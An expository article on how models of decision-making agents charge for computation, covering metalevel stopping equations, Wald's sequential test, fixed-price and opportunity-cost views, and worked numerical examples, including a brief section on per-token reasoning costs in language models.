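# The cost of computation in models of decision-making agents

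## How a model charges an agent for thinking

The cost of computation is the amount a modeller deducts from an agent's payoff for the thinking the agent does before it acts. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Computer scientists use such costs to design programs that allocate their running time well, while cognitive scientists and philosophers use them to ask how long a creature with limited time and energy should deliberate. The guiding principle is that an agent should stop thinking once the expected improvement in its choice is less than the cost of further thought. To apply this principle, a modeller has to specify the cost of a step of thinking, and this cost differs a good deal between models.

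### Computing and acting

Suppose a commuter at a bus stop can wait for the bus or walk to work. Before deciding, she recalls past mornings one at a time and counts how often the bus came on time. Each recollection is a computation, an internal step that changes what she knows but not the world. Walking to work is an action. Walking to the corner to see whether the bus is coming is also an action, even though she does it only to learn something, because the bus may arrive while she is away from the stop.

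The agent's mental state is everything internal to her that her next step can depend on, including her beliefs about the bus, which mornings she has recalled, and how many. The world state is the set of facts outside her, such as where the bus is, whether or not she knows them. The bus keeps moving while she thinks, but her thinking doesn't affect where it goes.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a case with the same structure and higher stakes. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives, and each run of a simulation gives her a noisy estimate of the damage to one city. The runs make her beliefs more precise, but only her final evacuation order affects what happens in the cities, so the model counts the runs themselves purely as a cost.

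*Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) defines the value of a way of thinking as the payoff it brings minus the cost of the thinking. Icard follows Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality in the 1950s, in treating an agent's limits of memory and processing as part of the problem it faces, just like the facts of its environment. By default, the cost is part of an outside theorist's description, so an agent can be subject to it without feeling any effort or keeping track of it.

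### A sure payoff and a gamble

In a smaller example that can be calculated exactly, an agent must choose between two actions. Action A gives a certain reward of 0.5. Action B gives a reward of either 1 or nothing. The probability that B gives 1 is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent initially considers the two probabilities equally likely. Before choosing, the agent can simulate B as often as it likes. Each simulation counts as one computation and succeeds with the same unknown probability as the real action.

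Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, a paper on how programs should choose which courses of action to simulate, use this very choice as an example. A success is twice as likely if B's chance is 2/3 as it is if the chance is 1/3, and a failure is half as likely. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each failure halves them. The odds start at 1 to 1, so after *s* successes and *f* failures they are

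$$2^{s}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{f}=2^{\,s-f}.$$

Let *k* be the number of successes minus the number of failures. The probability that B's chance of success is 2/3 is then $2^k/(1+2^k)$, and B's expected payoff is 1/3 plus one third of that probability. Both depend only on *k*, so an agent that has seen nine successes and eight failures knows exactly as much about B as one that has seen a single success.

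| *k* | Odds for 2/3 | Probability of 2/3 | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 | 0.630 |

When *k* is negative, B's payoff falls below 0.5 by the same amounts (0.444 at *k* = −1, 0.4 at *k* = −2), and the agent does better by taking A.

When a simulation fails, the agent loses only the charge for running it. The example therefore differs from what statisticians call bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which every trial brings a real win or loss. Programs for the board game Go had borrowed their rules for choosing simulations from bandit problems. Hay and colleagues object that these rules steer a program away from moves that currently look poor, as though simulating them were itself a loss. The rules also include no way to decide when to stop, because their designers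 assumed an endless sequence of trials.

### Why thinking needs a price

Suppose simulations are free. An agent that chooses at once gets 0.5 on average. If it first runs one simulation, then takes B after a success and A after a failure, it averages 0.528. Three simulations raise the average to 0.540, and five raise it to 0.548. An agent that knew B's true chance of success would average 0.583. No finite number of simulations reaches that ceiling, so the agent never has a reason to stop.

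Something similar holds for decisions in general: free information never lowers the expected payoff of the final choice. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let *g*(*e*, *a*) stand for the probability of result *e* multiplied by the expected payoff of action *a* given that result. An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result, while an agent that does not look must settle on one action for all of them. The first expects the left-hand side below and the second the right-hand side:

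$$\sum_e \max_a g(e,a)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e g(e,a).$$

The left-hand side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has looked can always ignore the result and act as it would have anyway. It is larger if no single action is best under every possible result. Tuisov (2027) uses the same argument in *Search as Computation Allocation* to show that a computation never has negative value before its cost is subtracted.

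The proof requires that looking does not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. His test is an action that changes the match, so the theorem does not cover it. The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action given those beliefs. When the agent only thinks, it may have no experimental result from which to revise its beliefs, only a sudden insight. For that case Skyrms needs a different condition, which is that the agent trusts its own future opinion. If it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability of 0.7, then on that supposition it must give the claim a probability of 0.7 now.

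The theorem can fail when such conditions do not hold, and Schwarz rejects its unqualified conclusion in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Wheeler reports the usual Bayesian reply, which he calls lore, that every apparent exception contains a hidden cost of learning. Once that cost is counted, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between a better choice and the cost of reaching it. Even a defender of the theorem therefore needs a separate term for that cost.

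Tuisov compares a price with two other ways to make an agent stop thinking, a fixed budget and exact search. Under a fixed budget, thinking is free until the budget runs out. The agent in the running example might as well use the whole budget, and the modeller can't tell from such a model whether the last simulations were worth running. In exact search, the agent stops only when it can prove that its answer is the best, as some route-finding programs do. With B it can never prove this, because $2^k$ is finite for every *k*. A price lets the agent weigh the cost of each further step against what the step might bring, provided that the modeller can express thinking and payoff in a common unit.

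### The stopping equation

When computation has a cost, an agent must decide when to stop thinking and act. A metalevel decision process models this choice. Its states are the agent's mental states, and in each one the agent can either perform a computation or stop and act. In the version that Hay and colleagues define, a state is a record of the results so far, which starts out empty. Each computation has a cost and adds a result to the record. The probability of each possible result follows from what the agent already believes. When the agent stops, it receives the expected payoff of whichever action then looks best.

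In the running example, the record shrinks to a single number, *k*, which holds everything that bears on B. That number would not be enough if each simulation cost more than the last. The agent would then also have to count its simulations, because the next one would cost more after nine successes and eight failures than after one success, even though *k* is the same in both cases.

Write *m* for a mental state, *U*(*m*) for the expected payoff from stopping there, *m*′ for the mental state after computation *c*, and *V*(*m*) for the most that the agent can expect from *m* onwards. Then

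$$V(m)=\max\Big\{\,U(m),\;\max_{c}\big(\mathbb{E}[V(m')\mid m,c]-\mathrm{cost}\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is what the agent gets by acting now. The second is what it can expect to get if it performs the best available computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of that computation. The agent stops computing and acts when the first term is at least as large as the second.

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final choice from a computation, minus its cost, or $\mathbb{E}[V(m')\mid m,c]-\mathrm{cost}-U(m)$. Since $V(m')$ allows for further thinking, it includes the benefits and costs of any later computations. The agent stops thinking exactly when no computation has a positive value.

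At *k* = 0, running one simulation and then choosing immediately raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.528, so the simulation is worth running if it costs less than 0.028. At *k* = 1, the agent would take B, for an expected payoff of 0.556. One more simulation would raise that figure to 0.6 with probability 5/9 or lower it to 0.5 with probability 4/9, so the average is still 0.556. The agent would learn something about B, but the simulation would be worthless on its own because neither result makes A the better choice. Two simulations from *k* = 1 can help, because with probability 2/9 both fail, *k* drops to −1 and the agent switches to A. This makes the pair worth 0.012 on average before subtracting their cost.

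The myopic rule tells an agent to continue only if the next computation alone would be worth its cost. An agent that follows this rule stops at *k* = 1, however small the cost. Callaway and colleagues describe the same problem in the tornado case, where one simulation may leave too much doubt to rule out an evacuation but two could be enough to decide. Always running the most informative computation can also work badly. Tuisov constructs problems in which that policy captures an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

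Tuisov notes that solving the equation is generally as hard as the search problem it concerns. This revives an old worry about regress, because an agent that first had to calculate how long to think would have to think about that too. Icard answers that the agent need not do the calculation, and that the theorist uses it to judge from outside how well the agent's habits of thinking serve the agent.

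The theorem about free information is older than the equation. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proved a version in a 1920s note that was unpublished in his lifetime, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another to a 1931 paper. Most writers cite the proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Howard's 1966 work on the value of information supplied the idea that others then applied to thinking itself. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, asked which of several methods, including Monte Carlo simulation, would be the most economic way to analyse a bidding problem. In the same year, Good independently proposed choosing computations by their expected benefit to control search in chess.

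### What the cost may depend on

So far, "cost" in the equation has been an unspecified number. In its most general form, it is a function, cost(*w*, *m*, *c*), of the world state *w*, the mental state *m* and the computation *c*. Of four positions on the cost of thinking, the first three each restrict this function in a different way, and the fourth leaves it unrestricted.

| Position | Form of the cost | At the bus stop |
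|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | One number *p* in every state | Each morning she recalls takes the same small effort |
| Opportunity cost of time | Value of a unit of time × duration of *c* | Minutes spent thinking are minutes not spent earning |
| Varies with the mental state only | cost(*m*, *c*) | The twentieth morning is harder to recall than the first |
| Varies with the world state too | cost(*w*, *m*, *c*) | A minute costs more on a day when her office docks pay for lateness |

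Hay and colleagues use a fixed cost per computation, which they call a simplification. Callaway and colleagues also give every computation the same cost in the problems they test. Tuisov lets the cost of a computation depend on the record of earlier ones, which makes it a function of the mental state. A fixed cost is a special case of a cost that varies only with the mental state, which is itself a special case of the general form.

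The opportunity-cost view is independent of that ordering, because it concerns what determines the size of the cost. In Icard's account, memory, energy and time have no value in themselves, and using them for one purpose costs whatever they would have brought in another. In many models, the value of a unit of time is the agent's reward rate, its long-run average reward per unit of time. If that rate is constant and every computation takes the same amount of time, an observer of a single decision couldn't distinguish the resulting cost from a fixed cost per computation.

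A cost that depends on the world raises a difficulty of its own, since the agent may not know which world state it is in. It can then enter only an average in its stopping equation, weighted by its beliefs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(w,m,c)\mid m]=\sum_w P(w\mid m)\,\mathrm{cost}(w,m,c).$$

This average can change when the agent's beliefs change, even if the cost itself depends only on the world. Suppose a minute of thought costs the commuter 0.04 if her office is docking pay today and 0.01 if it is not, and she assigns a probability of 1/4 to the office docking pay. Her expected cost is 0.0175 a minute. If she then remembers a notice announcing the deduction for today, her expected cost rises to 0.04, although nothing at the office has changed.

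## The view that every step has one fixed price

The commuter's expected cost changes with her beliefs because the cost depends on something she doesn't know. This cannot happen if every computation costs the same amount *p* in every state. An agent that has performed *N* computations has then paid *pN*, whatever it was thinking about. Hay and colleagues show that the value of any stopping rule comes down to two averages:

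$$\text{value}=\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff of the chosen action}]-p\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

A fixed price measures the cost of thinking in the same units as the reward for acting. In the running example, where the reward is 1, a price of 0.005 per simulation is equivalent to lowering the chance of winning by half a percentage point. The modeller chooses only one number, and can prove a good deal about how an optimal agent behaves before choosing it.

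### Wald's sequential test

Statisticians studied fixed prices before anyone applied them to thinking. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a problem at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University led Abraham Wald to sequential analysis, in which a tester decides after each observation whether to make another. The classic method, the sequential probability ratio test, goes back to Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester tracks how many times more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under another. When this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one, the tester stops and accepts the hypothesis under which the results are more probable.

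In the running example the ratio is $2^k$. An agent that simulates B until *k* reaches 2 or −2 therefore carries out Wald's test with limits of 4 and 1/4. It identifies B's true chance of success with probability 0.8 and needs 3.6 simulations on average. An agent that fixes the number of simulations in advance needs seven to be right as often, because with five it is right only 79% of the time. The sequential agent saves effort by stopping after two simulations if both succeed or both fail.

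Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this advantage is general. Among all tests that are no more likely to err in either direction, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculate the saving for evidence that arrives continuously with random noise, a case that many step-by-step tests approximate. If the tester sets the same limit on both kinds of error, the saving lies between 36% and 75%. It is 41% at an error rate of 20%, 51% at 5% and 58% at 1%. It approaches 75% very slowly, reaching 74% only at an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. If the two limits differ, the saving under the less favourable hypothesis can be close to zero.

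In Wald's test, the tester chooses the error rates, and the calculation includes no price. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) instead assigns a cost to both wrong actions and sampling. It characterises the best rule for a wide range of sampling costs and gives explicit solutions for two actions and a linear cost, meaning a fixed price per observation. In that setting, the price determines how much error the agent should tolerate.

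The fixed price also keeps the limits constant. An agent that reaches a ratio of 4 has the same prospects after twenty observations as after two, because the next observation costs the same and is just as informative. If each observation cost more than the last, the agent would have to accept weaker evidence as the test went on.

### Separating the action from the delay

Wald's tester pays for physical observations. To charge for thoughts in the same way, a modeller has to separate the cost of thinking from the merits of the action that follows. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald did this in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of the relevant chapter, sets out the steps. The utility of taking action *A* after a sequence of computations *S* could depend on *A* and *S* in any way at all. Russell and Wefald write it as an intrinsic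 utility, which *A* would have without any delay, minus a cost:

$$U(A\text{ after }S)=U_I(A)-C(A,S).$$

They then assume that the cost is the same whichever action the agent goes on to take, and that it depends only on how long the computations last. This leaves a time cost, $TC(|S|)$, where $|S|$ is the duration of *S*. If the agent would have taken action α without thinking and takes $\alpha_S$ afterwards, the value of the computations is

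$$U_I(\alpha_S)-U_I(\alpha)-TC(|S|).$$

The assumption that the cost of thinking is the same whichever action follows can fail, as it does for a commuter choosing between walking and taking the bus. If she thinks for two minutes and then walks, she arrives two minutes later than she could have, but if she then waits for the bus, she loses nothing, because she would have been standing at the stop anyway. The assumption suits a chess program better, since its clock runs at the same rate whichever move it plays.

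A modeller who derives a fixed price from a time cost must also assume that every computation takes equally long and that every unit of time costs the same. Hay and colleagues refer to work by Harada for the precise conditions under which a fixed price is valid.

### The running example at a fixed price

Suppose the agent simulates B until *k* reaches *b* or −*b*. The same boundary serves on both sides because A is better than B at −*k* by exactly as much as B is better than A at *k*. Let *d* be the probability that the agent stops on the side that matches B's true chance, minus the probability that it stops on the other side. The odds at the boundary are $2^b$ to 1, so

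$$d=\frac{2^b-1}{2^b+1}.$$

If *k* reaches *b*, the agent takes B, whose expected payoff is then 0.5 + *d*/6. If *k* reaches −*b*, it takes A and gets 0.5. The two outcomes are equally likely before the simulations start, so simulating raises the agent's expected payoff by *d*/12.

To find the average number of simulations, note that each one moves *k* a step towards the correct boundary with probability 2/3 and a step away from it with probability 1/3. The average movement is therefore one third of a step. By the time the agent stops, *k* has moved *bd* steps in the correct direction on average, which takes an average of 3*bd* simulations. The expected gain after paying for them is

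$$\frac{d}{12}-3bdp=d\left(\frac{1}{12}-3bp\right).$$

At a price of 0.005, the boundaries compare as follows.

| Boundary *b* | Probability of being right about B | Average simulations | Gain before paying | Gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 3.6 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 7.0 | 0.065 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 10.6 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

The best boundary is 2, and it stays 2 for any price between about 0.0044 and 0.0085. At higher prices, up to 1/36 (about 0.028), the agent should stop at 1, and above that it should choose without simulating. Between 0.0024 and 0.0044, it should continue to 3.

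### How long an optimal agent computes

Hay and colleagues prove a limit on the average amount of thinking that holds for any problem with a fixed price and bounded payoffs. The value of perfect information is the amount by which the agent's expected payoff would rise if it knew everything relevant before choosing. An optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the price:

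$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{p}.$$

The theorem holds because an optimal agent does at least as well as one that chooses immediately, so its computations must improve its choice by at least their average cost, $p\,\mathbb{E}[N]$. They cannot improve it by more than perfect information would. In the running example, perfect information is worth 1/12, or 0.083, so at a price of 0.005 the theorem limits the average to at most 16.7 simulations. The actual average is 3.6, so the limit is loose, but a modeller can calculate it without working out the optimal rule.

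If every computation has the same positive cost, an optimal agent stops with probability one. If it had a positive probability of never stopping, its expected number of computations would be infinite, and so would its expected total cost, which no bounded payoff could offset.

The actual number of computations can still exceed any given figure, as Hay and colleagues show with the running example. At boundary 2, if one of the first two simulations succeeds and the other fails, the agent returns to *k* = 0 with the same beliefs it had at the start. If it was right to begin simulating, it is right to continue, because the simulations it has already run don't change how useful the next one can be from that state.

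Hay and colleagues print the probability of returning to 0 as 1/3. The correct figure is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, whichever chance of success B has. This agrees with the table's average of 3.6 simulations, because each pair of simulations ends the process with probability 5/9, so the agent needs 9/5 pairs on average. The argument holds for any probability above zero, so the error does not affect it. The probability that the agent is still undecided is (4/9)⁵, or 1.7%, after ten simulations and 0.03% after twenty.

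Hay and colleagues write in their introduction that an optimal policy may "compute forever". Taken literally, this conflicts with their theorem that such a policy stops with probability one. Their example supports the weaker claim that the agent is not certain to stop within any fixed number of simulations, although the probability that it is still running shrinks towards zero.

The example also shows that an optimal agent sometimes spends more on a decision than the decision is worth. Perfect information about B is worth 0.083, and seventeen simulations cost 0.085. About once in 660 decisions, the agent is back at 0 after sixteen simulations and rightly begins a seventeenth.

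### The myopic rule and its guarantees

In the running example, an agent that follows the myopic rule stops as soon as *k* reaches 1 or −1. At a price of 0.005, it therefore earns 0.023, while the optimal agent earns 0.032. The gap widens as the price falls toward zero, with the myopic agent's gain approaching 0.028 and the optimal agent's approaching 0.083.

The myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. Hay and colleagues prove that if an agent following the rule would continue computing, an optimal agent would too. The myopic agent continues only when performing one computation and then choosing is better than choosing now. The optimal agent could do the same, so choosing now cannot be its best option.

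A myopic agent's decision to stop is reliable only if it would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. In that case, no single computation, at any point, would raise the expected payoff of the final choice by more than *p*. A series of *N* computations would raise it by at most $p\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ on average, which is the expected cost of the series, so the optimal agent stops as well. At *k* = 1 and a price of 0.005, the condition fails because a failed simulation leads back to *k* = 0, where the myopic agent would continue. Once the price reaches 1/36, the condition holds everywhere because the myopic agent stops in every state.

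Hay and colleagues use this condition to derive a firm limit on the number of computations in a related problem. Action A still has a known payoff, λ, but B's chance of success may now be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent initially considers every value equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* simulations, it estimates B's chance as

$$\mu=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Another success would raise this estimate by (1 − μ)/(*n* + 3), and another failure would lower it by μ/(*n* + 3). A further simulation helps most when the two actions look equally good, so that μ = λ. It then succeeds with probability λ, in which case the agent switches to B and expects to gain (1 − λ)/(*n* + 3). On average, then, no single simulation can be worth more than

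$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n+3}.$$

This quantity falls as *n* grows. Once it has dropped to the price, a myopic agent stops, and it would also stop in every later state. The optimal agent must therefore stop too. Solving for *n* gives at most λ(1 − λ)/*p* − 3 simulations. Since λ(1 − λ) is never more than 1/4, the number is at most 1/(4*p*) − 3 whatever A pays. At a price of 0.01 that is 22. (The printed proof cites the theorem about continuing, but this step needs the one about stopping.)

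A limit of this kind makes the optimal rule easy to compute, because a program can work backwards through the possible combinations of successes and failures. With at most 22 simulations, there are only 276 combinations. If each simulation's price were a tenth as high, there would be about a hundred times as many.

The running example has no such limit because the agent knows from the outset that B's chance of success is either 1/3 or 2/3. After nine successes and nine failures, it knows as little about which is correct as it did before the first simulation. If every chance between 0 and 1 were possible, the same results would give the agent good reason to think that B's chance is close to one half, and another simulation would hardly change its estimate.

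Callaway and colleagues measured how much the myopic rule loses at different prices. In one test, an agent predicts which of two outcomes will occur, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. It can first perform up to 29 computations, each giving noisy evidence. The true value of a computation, before its cost, lies between the improvement from that computation alone and the value of perfect information. They therefore approximated it by a weighted combination of the two, less a multiple of the price. At a price of 0.1, the improvement from a single computation received all the weight, so the myopic calculation was correct. At 0.001, perfect information received the larger weight. A rule that learned the weights from practice scored 7% to 36% higher than the myopic rule at prices low enough for the optimal agent to compute more than once.

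In another test, the agent chose among two to five actions and could run up to 24 simulations, at prices from 0.0001 to 0.1. The optimal rule scored 0.66 on average. The myopic rule, which stopped too early, scored 0.60, while a rule that ignored the price and always deliberated for as long as possible scored only 0.20.

Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that valuing each computation as though it were the last is not justified in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello clearly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, while examining far fewer positions.

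Deciding which computation to perform is harder than deciding when to stop, even at a fixed price. Hay and colleagues give an example with three actions. A risky action has a payoff of −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, a safer one has a payoff of 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known payoff. Inspecting either uncertain action costs 0.2 and reveals its exact payoff. If the known payoff is 0, the agent should inspect the risky action first, which yields an average of 1.05 after costs, compared with 1.01 for inspecting the safer one first. If the known payoff is 1, it should inspect the safer action first, for an average of 1.20 compared with 1.14, because it now has a good fallback if the safer action turns out badly. The agent therefore cannot rank its computations by looking at each action separately, although a theorem of Gittins shows that this is possible in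 a large class of bandit problems.

### Prices in practice

Hay and colleagues also tried a fixed price in a program that played Go on a 9×9 board. The program simulated games to choose a move, and it stopped when the upper limit on the value of another simulation fell below the price. It had no prior probabilities for the quality of a move, so it calculated this limit from the number of simulations and the share of simulated games that each of the best moves had won. If the leading move has won 55% of 1,000 simulated games and its nearest rival 50% of another 1,000, their formula gives a limit of about 0.00003. If the percentages are the same after 2,000 games each, the limit is about 0.0000005.

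The program saved any simulations it did not use for later moves, so the price represented a simulation's possible value later in the game. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this value accurately, so they tried a range of prices. At a price of one millionth, their program almost always did better than UCT, the bandit-based method that Go programs were using. With 10,000 simulations available per move, it won 64% of its games against UCT. Its advantage was largest when a moderate number of simulations was available. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little later.

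Cognitive scientists have applied the same framework to people. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a 2022 model by Callaway and others that treats human planning as a metalevel decision process. Its computations are steps of mental simulation, and the value of a step takes into account the further steps it makes possible.

The other application that Oh and Gobet describe concerns language models. These can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024, De Sabbata and others trained models with a fixed charge γ for each token of reasoning. If *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* a chain of *l*(*z*) tokens, the chain earns the reward

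$$R=\log P(y\mid z,x)-\log P(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z).$$

The two logarithms together measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ, the price per token, is 0.001. If the model would answer correctly with probability 0.9 without any reasoning, raising that probability to 1 would increase its logarithm by only 0.105, so a chain of more than 105 tokens cannot be worthwhile. If the initial probability is 0.1, the logarithm could increase by 2.3, and a chain of up to 2,300 tokens might be worthwhile. The limit is again the greatest possible improvement divided by the price. Oh and Gobet report that the trained models wrote longer chains for harder problems, although the price per token was the same for all problems.

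This price differs from the one in the stopping equation in timing and unit. The trainer knows the correct answer and can calculate the reward once a chain is finished, but the model has to learn when to stop without access to the answer. The price is also measured in log-probability, so raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. The second improvement would be worth fifty times as much to someone who receives a fixed sum for each correct answer.

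### Whether the price is a free number

Critics may object that the theory does not fix *p*. In the running example, whether an agent stops at 1, 2 or 3, a modeller can find a price that makes that boundary optimal. The price may then seem merely to restate the observation.

A price can stand for a limit on resources, which a modeller may be able to measure separately. *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) derives a price from such a limit for programs that learn to play Atari video games. The agent selects among routines that each last for several steps. Following a routine costs nothing extra, but choosing a new one costs a fixed amount η, so a routine that lasts ten steps costs about η/10 per step. Harb and colleagues begin with an agent that maximises its reward while keeping its expected deliberation cost within a budget. They then use the standard method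 of Lagrange multipliers to replace the budget with a penalty, subtracting η times the deliberation cost from the reward. The multiplier η acts as the price of the scarce resource.

The same relation holds in the running example. Suppose an agent may vary the number of simulations it uses per decision, but must average no more than 3.6 over many decisions. Its best rule is to stop at a boundary of 2. Any rule that gave a higher payoff within that allowance would also be better at a price of 0.005 per simulation, but stopping at 2 is already the best rule at that price. A modeller who knew the allowance could therefore infer that the price lies between 0.0044 and 0.0085 without seeing where the agent stops. Harb and colleagues set η directly instead of inferring it from a budget, because solving the problem with an explicit budget takes a lot of computation and does not suit their learning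 method.

The more important part of the reply is that a modeller sets the price once and must then accept what it implies elsewhere. Suppose an agent stops at 2 in the running example and the modeller concludes that its price is between 0.0044 and 0.0085. At that price, the agent should stop at 3 or 4 if every payoff doubles, and at 5 or 6 if every payoff is ten times as large. If it still stopped at 2, the model would be wrong. The model also predicts that, at the original payoffs, the agent is right about B in 80% of both its quick and its slow decisions, since it always stops with the same odds.

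The strength of this reply depends on how modellers fit the price. Hay and colleagues used one price for Go under several limits on the number of simulations, and it did well at most of them. This is modest support, because they had picked the price after seeing how it performed in such games, and they expected a fixed value to work only for a given type of problem and a given program. If a modeller chooses a new price for every task, the objection stands, since some price will match almost any average amount of thinking.

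## The view that the cost is what the agent could have earned by acting

The objection that the cost of computation is a free parameter is much weaker if a modeller can calculate that cost from the agent's circumstances. The opportunity-cost view offers a way to do so. According to this view, thinking is costly only because it delays action, and the cost of a computation is whatever the agent could have earned in the same time by doing something else.

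Economists treat the cost of any scarce thing this way. Icard cites Lionel Robbins, who in 1934 equated the cost of a thing with what one must give up to get it. He also cites a more exact analysis, going back to Robert Nozick, in which the cost of an option is the value of what the agent would have done with the same resources if the option had been unavailable. If the commuter at the bus stop could not think about the bus, she would set off for work at once, so two minutes of thought cost her whatever she would gain by arriving two minutes earlier. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) grant that neurons use energy when they fire, but hold that "all costs are ultimately opportunity costs", since the agent could have used that energy for something else too.

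### The forager's rule

The calculation comes from the study of foraging. Suppose a berry bush yields 10 berries in the first minute of picking, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the following minutes, then nothing. The next bush is two minutes' walk away. An animal that leaves each bush after two minutes collects 18 berries every four minutes, or 4.5 a minute. It averages 4.8 if it leaves after three minutes and 4.7 if it leaves after four. It should therefore leave after three, because a fourth minute would bring only 4 berries, less than its average of 4.8.

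The ecologist Eric Charnov stated the general rule in 1976 as the marginal value theorem. A forager should leave its current patch when the return there falls below its average return from the whole environment. If the walk between bushes took twelve minutes, the best possible average would be about 1.8 berries a minute, and the animal should stay for all five minutes.

Boureau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to thinking. An agent that is still deliberating resembles an animal still foraging at one bush, and it can use its average reward rate to estimate what its time is worth elsewhere. Without this average, the agent would have to compare all its alternatives, like a child with two dollars to spend comparing every sweet in the shop.

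They add that the rule is myopic. An employer who trains a weak employee loses time now but gains it back later, and comparing this week's return with the average would miss that gain. Similarly, in the running example at *k* = 1, an agent that compared the return from each single simulation with its reward rate would stop however low the rate. The forager avoids this mistake because a bush's yield only falls. A thinking agent has to use the reward rate as the cost of time in the full stopping equation.

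### From a reward rate to a price

Puelma Touzel, Cisek and Lajoie (2022), in *Performance-gated deliberation*, consider an agent that makes a long series of choices. Let $R_i$ be the reward from choice *i* and $T_i$ the time from the start of that choice to the start of the next. The agent's reward rate is

$$\rho=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_i}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

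The second equality holds if the agent meets independent choices of the same kind and always uses the same stopping rule. The rate is total reward divided by total time, which differs from the average of the rates in individual choices. An agent that earns 1 in one step and another 1 in the next nine has earned 2 in ten steps, a rate of 0.2. The average of its two rates is 0.56, which gives too much weight to the quick choice.

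Now let $\rho^*$ be the highest rate that any stopping rule achieves. Since no rule does better, every rule satisfies $\mathbb{E}[R]/\mathbb{E}[T]\le\rho^*$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\rho^*\,\mathbb{E}[T]\le 0.$$

Only a rule that achieves $\rho^*$ makes the left-hand side equal to zero. The rule that earns the most reward per unit of time therefore also maximises expected reward minus $\rho^*$ for each unit of time. Once the agent knows $\rho^*$, it can subtract this fixed amount per unit of time and make each choice without considering the rest of the series.

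The charge applies to all of the agent's time, including the time it spends acting. If action B took ten steps longer than A, the agent would have to deduct $10\rho^*$ from B's payoff.

Puelma Touzel and colleagues describe the same problem with two costs. Deliberating for a time *t* costs ρ*t*. Committing to an action costs the difference between the largest possible reward and the reward the agent now expects. The first cost grows as the agent deliberates, while the second tends to shrink. An agent that maximises its reward rate minimises their sum.

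The agent needs $\rho^*$ to find the best rule and needs the best rule to know $\rho^*$, so a modeller finds both by looking for a fixed point. She starts with any positive value of ρ, finds the best stopping rule for that value, calculates the rule's reward rate and uses this rate as the next value of ρ. She repeats this until the rate equals the value she used. Only one value works, because the largest achievable value of $\mathbb{E}[R]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}[T]$ falls steadily as ρ rises and so reaches zero just once.

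### The running example with a delay between choices

Suppose the agent in the running example faces the same kind of choice over and over, with a new B each time. A simulation takes one step. After each choice comes an unavoidable delay of *D* steps, during which the agent can neither simulate nor earn. An agent that simulates until *k* reaches *b* or −*b* receives 0.5 + *d*/12 per choice on average and uses 3*bd* simulations, where *d* is $(2^b-1)/(2^b+1)$ as before. Its reward rate is

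$$\rho=\frac{\tfrac12+\tfrac{d}{12}}{D+3bd}.$$

| Boundary *b* | Rate at delay 50 | Rate at delay 100 | Rate at delay 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no simulation) | 0.01000 | 0.00500 | 0.00250 |
| 1 | 0.01035 | 0.00523 | 0.00263 |
| 2 | 0.01026 | 0.00531 | 0.00270 |
| 3 | 0.00991 | 0.00528 | 0.00273 |
| 4 | 0.00947 | 0.00519 | 0.00272 |

The best boundary is 1 at a delay of 50 steps, 2 at 100 and 3 at 200. The implied costs per simulation are about 0.0103, 0.0053 and 0.0027, respectively. Each lies within the range of fixed costs per simulation for which the same boundary is best.

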